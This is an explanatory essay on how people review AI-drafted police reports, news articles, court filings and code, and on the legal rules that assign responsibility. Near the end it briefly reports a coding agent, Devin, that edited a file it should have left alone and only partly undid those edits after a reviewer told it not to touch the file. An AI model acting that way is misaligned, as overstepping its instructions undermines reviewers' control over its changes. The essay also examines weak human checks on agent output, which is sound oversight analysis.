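State police policy requires troopers to check each draft against the footage and a supervisor to review the report, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The disclosure did not show whether this trooper had checked the draft. Where no law requires disclosure, the ruling may lead some officers to keep quiet about using AI, because a trooper who had used the same tool and said nothing might have persuaded the court.

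Fenzel's second ruling was milder. Police in Gilbert, a city in the same county, arrested a woman on 12 November after a family dispute and used Draft One for the report. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the narrative described no specific threats. He did find probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the report limited weight because it included little information about how much the AI had contributed.

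County prosecutors had already warned police about the problem in an email of 10 November, revealed in Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026). They admitted they did not know exactly what judges wanted, but offered a model disclosure. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes the disclosure, in which officers declare that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

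Draft One selects what to include from a recording and writes the first version of the account. The statement describes this poorly, though it could be true of a tool that tidies an officer's notes. An officer who signed it after using Draft One might be signing something false. Fenzel could also learn which sentences the AI had written from a saved draft, but not from the statement.

Courts will probably see more of these disputes. The forum post *AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern* reproduces a 2 December headline in which The Independent described AI police reports as a growing concern as more departments adopt them.

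### Writing down the officer's memory first

Even an accurate draft can damage evidence. The sergeant in Oklahoma City called his report "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. It included the colour of the car that the suspects had run from. Another officer had mentioned the colour, but the sergeant did not remember hearing it. The detail may well have been right, but in Draft One's default acknowledgement, officers confirm that a report matches their recollection, and the sergeant had no recollection of the colour.

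The ACLU's main argument concerns cases like this one. A recording and an officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence, and each includes things the other misses. The camera cannot record smells or whether a person seemed frightened or hostile to the officer. Memory is easy to alter, because people absorb later information and come to remember it as their own. Stanley argues that if the officer reads a draft based on the recording before giving an account, the court is left with one piece of evidence and a summary of it. The officer may later testify sincerely to having heard things that only the microphone picked up.

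These reports also pose a legal danger, because police generally need a good reason before searching someone. If the software picks up a remark that the officer never heard, that remark could end up in the report as justification for a search that had no proper basis at the time. Stanley also cites Ferguson's point that having to write down their reasons reminds officers of the limits on their power, and approving a ready-made explanation may not have the same effect.

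The ACLU wants officers to give their own account before they see the video or any other evidence, especially after a police shooting. It opposes AI drafts based on body-camera recordings, but suggests that officers could dictate what they remember and have a computer transcribe and lightly edit it. The department would keep the audio so that anyone could compare the officer's words with the report. California's law would still cover the report if generative AI had improved the wording.

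One thing officers like about Draft One is that it can supply details they have forgotten, such as the colour of a car, which dictation from memory cannot. A department could keep both the officer's own recollection and these details by asking officers to dictate first, then consult the recording and mark whatever they add from it. This would take longer than editing a finished draft, but it might still be quicker than typing the report, because most people speak faster than they type.

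## News articles: edited drafts, bulk production and pages published unread

Newspapers once had a system much like the dictation that the ACLU recommends for police. Reporters in the field telephoned their notes to a rewrite desk, where other journalists turned them into stories. In January 2026 Cleveland.com, the online home of Ohio's largest newspaper, *The Plain Dealer*, revived the rewrite desk, with AI writing the drafts and a reporter and an editor reviewing them. Other publishers produce many more articles with far fewer people, and some AI news products are published before anyone has read them.

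### From a reporter's notes to a published story

Oremus and Nover (2026), in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, describe how the Cleveland desk works:

1. The reporter does the interviews and types up the notes and quotations.
2. The desk's editor, Joshua Newman, prompts an AI tool to turn them into a full article.
3. Newman reviews the draft and changes it where necessary.
4. The reporter reviews it once more before publication.

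The reporter Hannah Drown, for example, sent in notes about the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, and the desk produced a 600-word article. Drown says she still outlines each story and decides what the news is. The AI writes the draft, but from facts and an outline that a person chose. The director of the night shelter, by contrast, first saw the appeal letter when it was finished.

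According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the AI is most likely to get quotations wrong. A slightly altered quotation is hard to spot because it still sounds like something the person would say, but a reporter can check it word for word against the notes. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, said in February that errors came up but none had reached publication, though she could only know about errors that somebody had found. One journalist told Oremus and Nover anonymously that AI stories went out with minimal guardrails. The paper's editor, Chris Quinn, replied that a reporter and an editor review every one.

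Atassi says reporters file as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for reporting. Drown spent some of that time at kitchen tables, listening to farmers talk about a proposed land deal. But Quinn told Oremus and Nover that he expects reporters in three outlying counties to file four stories a day. That leaves two hours per story, including the reporting, which is enough time to rewrite a press release but not to do much more.

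### Why the reporter is the cheapest checker

For *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what a human check costs. None had measured it, but an editor at the regional daily *Bergens Tidende* offered estimates. AI writes a short version of each finished article there, but not the articles themselves. The reporter and then an editor must check each short version.

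| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it too | 1 to 2 minutes |

At the top of these ranges, the two checks take four minutes, about as long as writing the short version by hand, although an editor would presumably read a handwritten version too. Roughly one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. The editor thought invented facts almost never appeared. The newspaper and its owner help fund Trattner's research centre, so he is not a neutral observer, but he explains convincingly that the checks are quick because the reporter has just written the article and already knows what a correct summary would look like. A clinician reading a drafted reply often has to work out the right answer first, which may be why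 reading the drafts took up so much of the time they saved in hospitals.

At Norway's largest newspaper, *VG*, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist reviews them. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

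### A reporter's name on a story she had not seen

Cleveland.com usually publishes AI-drafted stories under the reporter's name alone. If the reporter did little more than forward a press release or a transcript, the byline also names the "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the paper's parent company. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which no newspaper discloses using, but AI can make up quotations and Excel can't. The EU's exemption for reviewed text also lets some AI-generated articles go unlabelled.

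In September 2026 the site published an Express Desk story about a county official's resignation and put the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon, on it. She wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*). The site removed her name and added a correction. Quinn called the byline "a simple mistake" caused by a miscommunication between editors (Dynamics of Writing, 2026, *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline*).

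Durbin objected to her byline, not to the story's accuracy. But the named reporter's final review is half of the desk's safeguard, and in this case it cannot have happened. Readers tend to assume that the reporter named in a byline checked the facts, so a wrong byline misleads them. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) reports that in October, union members at two other Ohio papers demanded that their employer take their names off stories featuring an AI tool from USA TODAY Co.

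### Fifty-two stories in a day

The business site Quartz publishes nearly all its daily web reporting under one name. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles by Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026, on subjects from the best dog breeds for children to cybersecurity. Waugh put the total at about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources, apparently with heavy use of AI.

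An eight-hour day without a lunch break allows a little over nine minutes for each of the 52 articles. The average article would be about 385 words, which takes roughly a minute and a half to read once at an ordinary pace. That leaves about seven and a half minutes to find the story, read the source, prompt the AI, check names and figures, write a headline and publish. Even a twelve-hour day would allow less than 14 minutes per article.

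A reporter in Bergen can check a summary in less than nine minutes, but only because the reporter wrote the original. Someone rewriting other people's work on drug research, share prices and dogs lacks that advantage. In nine minutes, they can compare a short rewrite with its source and catch a wrong number, but they can't find out whether the source was right, so any mistake in the original is likely to end up in the Quartz version.

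Quartz used to present such work differently. In January 2025, *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* (Roush, 2025) relayed a count of 22 articles in one day from a "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", with a note calling them part of an experiment. The output has since more than doubled, and the byline is now a person's. That should make it easier to hold someone responsible, but Waugh found no biography or email address for Tolomia on the site. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought Quartz in 2025, and Waugh thinks it is putting its effort into newsletters, which appear to contain original journalism, while filling the website cheaply.

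### Thousands of articles a month

Brown Brothers Media buys established websites, on subjects such as space travel and parenting, and fills them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of these articles a month in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026). Former insiders told them that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. Later that year one of the brothers, Justin Brown, warned in a video that AI would take many jobs, including writers' jobs. In 2025 the company boasted of more than 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders cannot easily verify.

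If the company published 5,000 articles a month, five full-time employees could read them all at nine minutes each, the time available at Quartz, so volume alone does not prove that nobody read them. Harrison Dupré and Christian also found plagiarism and fake writers, which is stronger evidence of neglect. A real journalist can object to a false story published under their name, as Durbin did, or answer for it, but an invented one cannot.

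The company began deleting large amounts of content when the two reporters started asking questions. Deletion stops new readers from seeing an error, but people who already read it don't learn that it was wrong. Cleveland.com's correction about Durbin's byline was brief, but anyone who returned to the page could see that something had been wrong.

### Podcasts that failed the newspaper's own tests

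In December 2025 *The Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast", which turns the paper's articles into an audio briefing based on what each subscriber has read. Bailey Kattleman, the paper's head of product and design, explained the process to Chappell (2025) in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*. One language model converts an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the assembled episode. The second model's check was the last before the episode reached the listener, whereas at *VG* people check the text after the second model.

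Each subscriber gets a different episode, so no editor could listen to them all. Editors could check each article's script before the software assembles the episodes, but the process Kattleman described doesn't include that step.

For *‘Iterate through’*, Tani (2025) obtained the results of three rounds of internal tests at the *Post*, in which staff judged whether podcast scripts were fit to publish. In each round, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so some of the failures may have been harmless. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product review team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a warning label.

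The *Post*'s testers noticed the problems, unlike most of the physicians in Biro's simulation. But their verdict could not stop the release, so the test, however strict, was not an approval stage.

*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found invented and misattributed quotations within 48 hours of the podcasts' launch. Some scripts also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's. The head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us". The union asked why its members should support technology held to a lower standard than their own articles, which the newspaper corrects when they are wrong.

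The *Post* kept the podcasts going. A spokesperson replied, in TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, that digital products normally go through a public beta test and that this one was clearly labelled as a beta. A public test is a reasonable way to find out whether people like a synthetic voice, but a poor way to find invented quotations, because listeners have no reason to suspect them and the people misquoted never agreed to take part. The app advised listeners to check what they heard against the original articles, but the *Post* hoped to attract young people who listen on the move, few of whom will stop to do that.

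Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports that some newer publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy use AI systems to research, write and fact-check articles.

### A union contract that required a person

Journalists at *Politico* had more success than those at the *Post*, because their contract covered AI. The contract required the company to give notice of new AI tools and bargain over them, and to hold AI content to the same editorial standards as human reporting, according to Talking Biz News. The union took two products to arbitration. One, Live Summaries, covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate as they happened. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated policy reports for paying subscribers.

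In November 2025 the arbitrator found that *Politico* had broken the contract by launching both AI tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) reports, from the union's account, that the summaries had appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. The union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which *Politico*'s style rules forbid, and that the company removed errors quietly instead of correcting them in the usual way.

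Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the arbitrator's view that AI is "the clear winner" if the goal is speed and accuracy and accountability can be sacrificed. If both are required, he wrote, AI as *Politico* had used it could not yet compete. He was judging tools from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer errors. Better models would not have changed the finding on oversight, because the contract required human oversight regardless of accuracy.

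The NewsGuild announced that *Politico* agreed in May 2026 to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries. The ruling interprets one company's contract, so it doesn't require other publishers to have a person read AI text.

### Where the checks failed

An invented fact usually has to get past several people before it reaches readers. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes cases that went wrong at different points in that process.

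Some errors begin with the AI tool. *The New York Times* published an AI summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, in words he had never said. The summary may have been fair, but the mistake was to quote it without checking what he had actually said, which is the writer's job before it is the editor's.

Other errors get through because each organisation relies on the one before it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books and quoted nonexistent experts. Both newspapers apologised. The list was syndicated, meaning an outside supplier had sold it to newspapers ready to print. Looking up a title takes a few seconds, so everyone who handled the list probably assumed someone else had checked it.

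Editors also assume that writers are who they say they are. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match. *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, the same way in 2025. In June 2026 *Science* published an article by someone posing as the journalist Caroline Williams, who had dealt with the editors and sources only by email. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, the impostor relied heavily on AI, but the article was accurate. Although the fact-checking worked, *Science* had to withdraw the article because nobody had confirmed who wrote it.

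Without a record of how a piece was produced, editors may never be able to establish whether AI wrote it. The Martello Journal, a literary magazine, apologised in December 2026 for publishing a piece that it now believes AI wrote. Two detection programs rated the piece as certainly AI-generated. The contributor denied using AI and suggested that a grammar checker might be responsible, but had no notes or drafts to show (The Martello Journal, 2026, *We Got Hosed*). The editors admitted that they had overlooked the piece's flaws partly because they agreed with its opinions.

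A tracker of mishaps cannot give an error rate because it doesn't count the AI-assisted articles that went well. A total of 100 mishaps would be 1% of 10,000 articles but 0.001% of ten million, and *VG* alone uses AI on about 6,000 articles a month. The tracker also misses every error that nobody noticed, and an impostor with a matching invoice might still be getting commissions. Some entries are not factual errors. The Australian site Crikey, for example, removed articles because the writer had used ChatGPT to edit them, which its policy forbade.

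### What readers accept and what publishers gain

Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Oremus and Nover that most people say in surveys that they prefer journalism written by humans to content produced by AI, but that this could change if readers found AI-written articles useful. Gabriel Soto of Edison Research told Chappell that many podcast listeners accept AI tools in making a podcast but not as its host, although one in five had listened to an AI-narrated podcast.

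Readers also want to know when AI was used. The journalism institute Poynter says that its own data and the University of Minnesota's show disclosure is crucial to trust. This is awkward for publishers, because an honest label identifies the kind of article that most readers say they like less. Quinn reports a largely positive response from his readers, and says that stories an AI tool made from the paper's podcasts drew more than ten million page views in a year. But page views measure only clicks, and some readers may not have noticed who or what wrote the story.

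Publishers argue that without AI, these stories would often go unwritten. *The Plain Dealer*'s newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and the AI desk has restored some coverage of suburbs where the paper had closed its offices. One of the paper's AI tools, which scans transcripts of school board meetings, led Drown to a story about an overcrowded high school. A tool at the British publisher Reach found a local story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*.

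AI drafting can also free a reporter for harder work. The chief executive of the *Hexham Courant*'s owner told Press Gazette that an AI-assisted reporter largely filled the local paper for a week while a colleague investigated the 2023 felling of the famous tree at Sycamore Gap in northern England. The *Independent*'s claim of sixfold productivity is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own chief executive and refers to economic output, which can rise while accuracy falls.

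Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, worries that a paper that relies on AI for much of its writing will report what happened in a community but miss why it mattered. When no reporter would otherwise have covered a council meeting, even a flat account is an improvement, provided someone checks it. That argument hardly applies to Quartz, where most of the articles rewrite material that others have already published.

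## Court filings and the EU labelling rule: making a named person responsible

Quartz puts a reporter's name on its articles but gives readers no way to contact the reporter. By contrast, every filing in a US federal civil case must carry a signature, a postal address, an email address and a telephone number, and a judge can fine the person who signed it. An EU labelling rule that took effect in August 2026 lets publishers leave the label off AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone is responsible for its publication.

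### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In the United States, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each filing, and people without a lawyer to sign their own. Under the rule's text, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, judges must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

Under *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* (Florida Justice), a lawyer who signs a filing certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence or a good prospect of finding some. If the certification is wrong, the judge may punish the signer, and normally the signer's firm as well, but no more than is needed to deter a repeat.

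The duty to inquire makes this signature stricter than a police officer's statement that they have reviewed a report. A lawyer who sincerely believes that an invented case is real still breaks the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. Even so, Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

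The best-known AI case under the rule is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. One of the claimant's lawyers researched a filing with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that at least six of the decisions the filing cited did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the two lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up.

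In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel punished the lawyers partly because they stood by the invented cases after others had challenged them.

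### A brief from a firm with an AI policy

In January 2026, lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that their opponents' brief contained invented quotations and points of law. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to draft and condense arguments. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without looking up the cases himself.

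A day after the complaint, Rollo's side filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the invented sentences but still attributed the same false statements to the same cases. All the cases were real, so someone could catch the errors only by reading the judges' opinions, not just by checking that the cases existed.

The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances under Delaware's version of Rule 11 and did not punish the firm. On 13 November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She saw no point in sending him on a course, because he already led the firm's training.

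Sparing the firm gives other firms a good reason to write policies and train their staff, but less reason to check whether anyone follows the policies, which they could do by reviewing a few briefs each month before filing.

### An order from a judge's chambers

Judges and their staff draft with AI too. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order. In October he told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the original order, and that his chambers had issued it before the usual review. He said a second clerk would now check every draft, and staff would attach printed copies of the cases cited.

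Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so Wingate faced no fine under it. Yet an error in an order can do more damage than one in a brief, because people have to obey an order while they dispute it. Before a brief affects anyone, an opponent has every reason to attack it, and then a judge reads it.

### Do the sanctions deter anyone?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database of such cases in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually citations. It leaves out most mere accusations and any fake citation that no court discussed.

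The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives the total as 129 in about May 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

Lawyers account for a minority of the cases. Vaquill, a legal-data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally links 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers. Fining lawyers is unlikely to deter people who represent themselves, because someone who files one lawsuit in a lifetime has probably never heard of *Mata* and has no licence to lose.

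The fines have not stopped lawyers either. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about *Mata* would make other lawyers wary, but Willison (2025) called that hope naive. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

But a rising count does not prove that sanctions fail. The number of decisions depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI (*F*), the share of those that contain invented material (*h*) and the share of those that a court notices and writes about (*c*):

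decisions = *F* × *h* × *c*.

Nobody knows *F*. If American lawyers made 100,000 AI-assisted filings in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026, the 207 and 361 decisions would be about 2.1 and 1.2 per 1,000 filings. The rate would have fallen by more than 40% while the number of decisions rose by almost three quarters. These filing totals are invented, but AI use is certainly growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

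The number of citations per document may also be rising, and each extra citation is another chance of an error. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints that people without lawyers had written from scratch. It reports a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words in recent complaints that appeared to be AI-written, compared with 3.98 in complaints from before ChatGPT.

The count began to fall in 2026, when Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. By 23 November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the total for the quarter to about 200. Delay probably explains part of that steep drop, since courts take time to rule and Charlotin takes time to find the rulings. Rollo, for example, filed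 his brief in January and was fined in November. Courts may also be missing more errors because the mix may be shifting from invented cases to false descriptions of real ones, which are harder to spot.

To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check a random sample of filings from before and after a well-publicised sanction. Software could do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for the sources. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 55%, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models should do better, but they would still need access to the commercial databases that hold many court decisions.

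The penalties are often small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000. A lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour saves $800 by skipping two hours of checking. A $3,000 fine would outweigh that saving only if the chance of paying it were above about 27%. Most lawyers presumably worry more about their reputation, and some courts impose more than a fine. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

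Judges often base the penalty on what lawyers do after someone spots the error. Another appeals court said it would probably have been more lenient with a lawyer if she had been more forthcoming. An Oregon court called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. This approach encourages lawyers to confess quickly, which limits the harm to the other side, but a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught has less reason to check beforehand.

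### The EU exception for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, a business or other professional user must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reprints the exception, which applies if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. Both conditions must be met, so a publisher that takes responsibility for text nobody has read must still label it.

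The EU labelling rule does not cover private correspondence, including hospitals' replies to patients. It also does not cover fantasy novels or most advertising.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Text from before that date needs no label. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, did not give publishers more time. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* described the extension, then still a proposal, as applying to companies that provide AI systems. The final version gave those companies until 2 December to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and only for systems already on the market. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

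### What counts as proof of review

The European Commission (2026) defines human review strictly in its July guidelines. Someone with relevant knowledge and judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text. Spell-checking, automated review and a quick approval are not enough, and neither is an editorial policy on its own. If AI rewrites the substance after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exception.

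*The Washington Post*'s podcast tests would have failed this standard if the rule had covered them, because the testers could not stop a script from going out. The short article versions at *Bergens Tidende* should pass, since a reporter and an editor check each one against the original.

The voluntary code of practice requires much less evidence than the definition might suggest. Signatories outside the media must have a policy that names the person or company with editorial responsibility, gives contact details, and describes the staff and procedures for review. The code explicitly does not require them to document individual reviews. News organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures (see also Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

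A publisher whose editor checks every article could show a regulator the same policy as one whose editor approves fifty a day unread. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to look for signs such as invented quotations or an implausible number of articles under one name. Recording every review would burden small publishers, and a regulator who could read newsroom drafts might learn the names of confidential sources. Publishers could address both concerns by keeping the AI's draft with the published text and handing over the draft only in a dispute.

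### One flood guide, two rules

The disclosure rules for Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, depend on whether the author or an AI tool wrote the text. KDP's *Content Guidelines* define text as "AI-generated" if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Text is "AI-assisted" if the author wrote it, even if they used AI to suggest ideas or improve the writing. The guidelines require authors to tell Amazon about AI-generated content but not AI-assisted content, and do not require them to tell readers about either.

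Suppose a retired engineer regularly sells short guides to home safety, which makes the engineer a professional user under the EU rule. The latest guide explains how to protect a house from floods.

| How the engineer makes the guide | EU rule | Amazon's rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes it; the engineer checks every fact and rewrites half the sentences | No label | Tell Amazon |
| AI writes it; nobody checks it | Label | Tell Amazon |
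| The engineer writes it; AI condenses and reorganises it; the engineer checks the result | No label | Nothing to tell |
| The engineer writes it; AI condenses and reorganises it; nobody checks the result | Label | Nothing to tell |

The EU rule requires no label on the edited draft in the first row because a competent person has checked the guide and takes responsibility for it. Amazon requires the engineer to declare the same text, however much it has been edited, because AI produced the first version.

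The case in the last row is the most dangerous for a reader. If the AI shortened a chapter and dropped the instruction to switch off the electricity before entering a flooded cellar, the guide would still count as the engineer's own work under Amazon's rule. The EU label would at least warn readers that AI had altered the text. But in the first row, the missing EU label would tell nothing to a reader who simply prefers books by people.

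Amazon's question is usually easier to answer honestly, because authors know whether they wrote the first draft, but many people overestimate how carefully they have read something. It suits a bookseller that wants to track how many of its new books come from AI. But for a reader who needs correct advice about floods, it matters more whether someone competent checked the guide.

### The moral crumple zone

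Making someone responsible for AI-assisted work gives them a reason to check it, as research on automation bias suggests. It also means that anyone harmed by the work has someone to seek redress from.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control, and so protect the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed only that the control system had signalled a valve to close, not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the plant's operators.

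Rollo's case does not fit this description. He chose the tool, he could open every case he cited, and he decided when to file. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each would take two and a half hours. Rule 11 also made it harder to shift the blame to someone with less power. In his first letter to the court, Rollo pointed to an oversight in the paralegal's check, but the judge fined Rollo, who had signed the filing.

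People who represent themselves have a stronger complaint. They often cannot afford a lawyer and may have no subscription to a legal database, yet they sign under the same rule. Free tools such as those Hicks describes help them confirm that a case exists, but it takes some legal training to see that a brief misdescribes it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from even the leading legal research tools sold to lawyers. Under Rule 11, courts can punish the person who signed and sometimes their firm, but not the company that sold the tool.

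Editors could end up in a similar position if a publisher names one editor as responsible for hundreds of AI articles a week and blames that editor for the first invented quotation. The EU rule offers some protection because the labelling duty and the fine for breaking it fall on the company that uses the AI. Employees working under its instructions do not count as separate users. The company also decides how many articles each editor has to check. In *Leiske*, by contrast, the lawyer paid the fine and the firm paid nothing.

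## Software: from suggested lines to code written by agents

Programmers keep good records of who changed what, though they do not sign their code as lawyers sign briefs. Most projects use version control, software that stores every change to a program with the name of whoever submitted it, so that a team can trace a fault or undo a change. Over about five years, programmers have gone from accepting lines suggested by AI to approving whole changes written by it, and some changes now go into use without anyone reading them.

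### Four ways to change a donation page

Suppose the night shelter wants monthly donors to be able to replace an expired card on its website.

With inline completion, the shelter's programmer starts typing a function, a small named piece of a program, and the editor suggests how to continue, as an email program does. Unlike someone writing an email, the programmer can run the code at once to see what it does. The programmer decides where each piece goes and has at least glanced at every line.

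A coding agent can instead write the whole change and wait for approval. The programmer describes the new form, and the agent reads the existing files, edits several of them, runs the tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows every line added or removed. The website stays the same until someone accepts the pull request and merges it into the main version. A reviewer can also send it back. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a case in which an agent called Devin changed a file it should have left alone. The reviewer wrote "Don't edit this file at all", then had to repeat the request because the next version undid only some of the edits.

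An agent can write code overnight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code, gives an example in *Running auto mode in production*. A user called Kai describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to review.

While an agent works, it also runs commands on the programmer's computer, and some of these could do damage before any pull request exists. In the third arrangement, the agent asks permission only before risky actions. It can read files and edit the shelter's code freely, because version control can undo the edits, but it has to ask before it deletes anything from the donor database.

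In the fourth arrangement, tests replace the human reviewer. A test is a short program that runs the new code and compares the result with the expected one. If every test passes, the change merges automatically and the new form goes live. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which a project merged a small change by OpenAI's agent Codex within about a day, after the change had passed all 14 automated checks and with no recorded discussion by a human reviewer.

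In the terms that Feng and colleagues use, the shelter's programmer has gone from operator to approver to observer.

### How much code there is to read

Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, average daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the filing does not define a contribution or specify how much of the code reaches users without human changes.

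Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague spent half an hour reading them, or 18 seconds per line. If the engineer later contributed 4,500 lines a day, the same half hour would allow 0.4 seconds per line. Reading at the old pace would take 22.5 hours a day.

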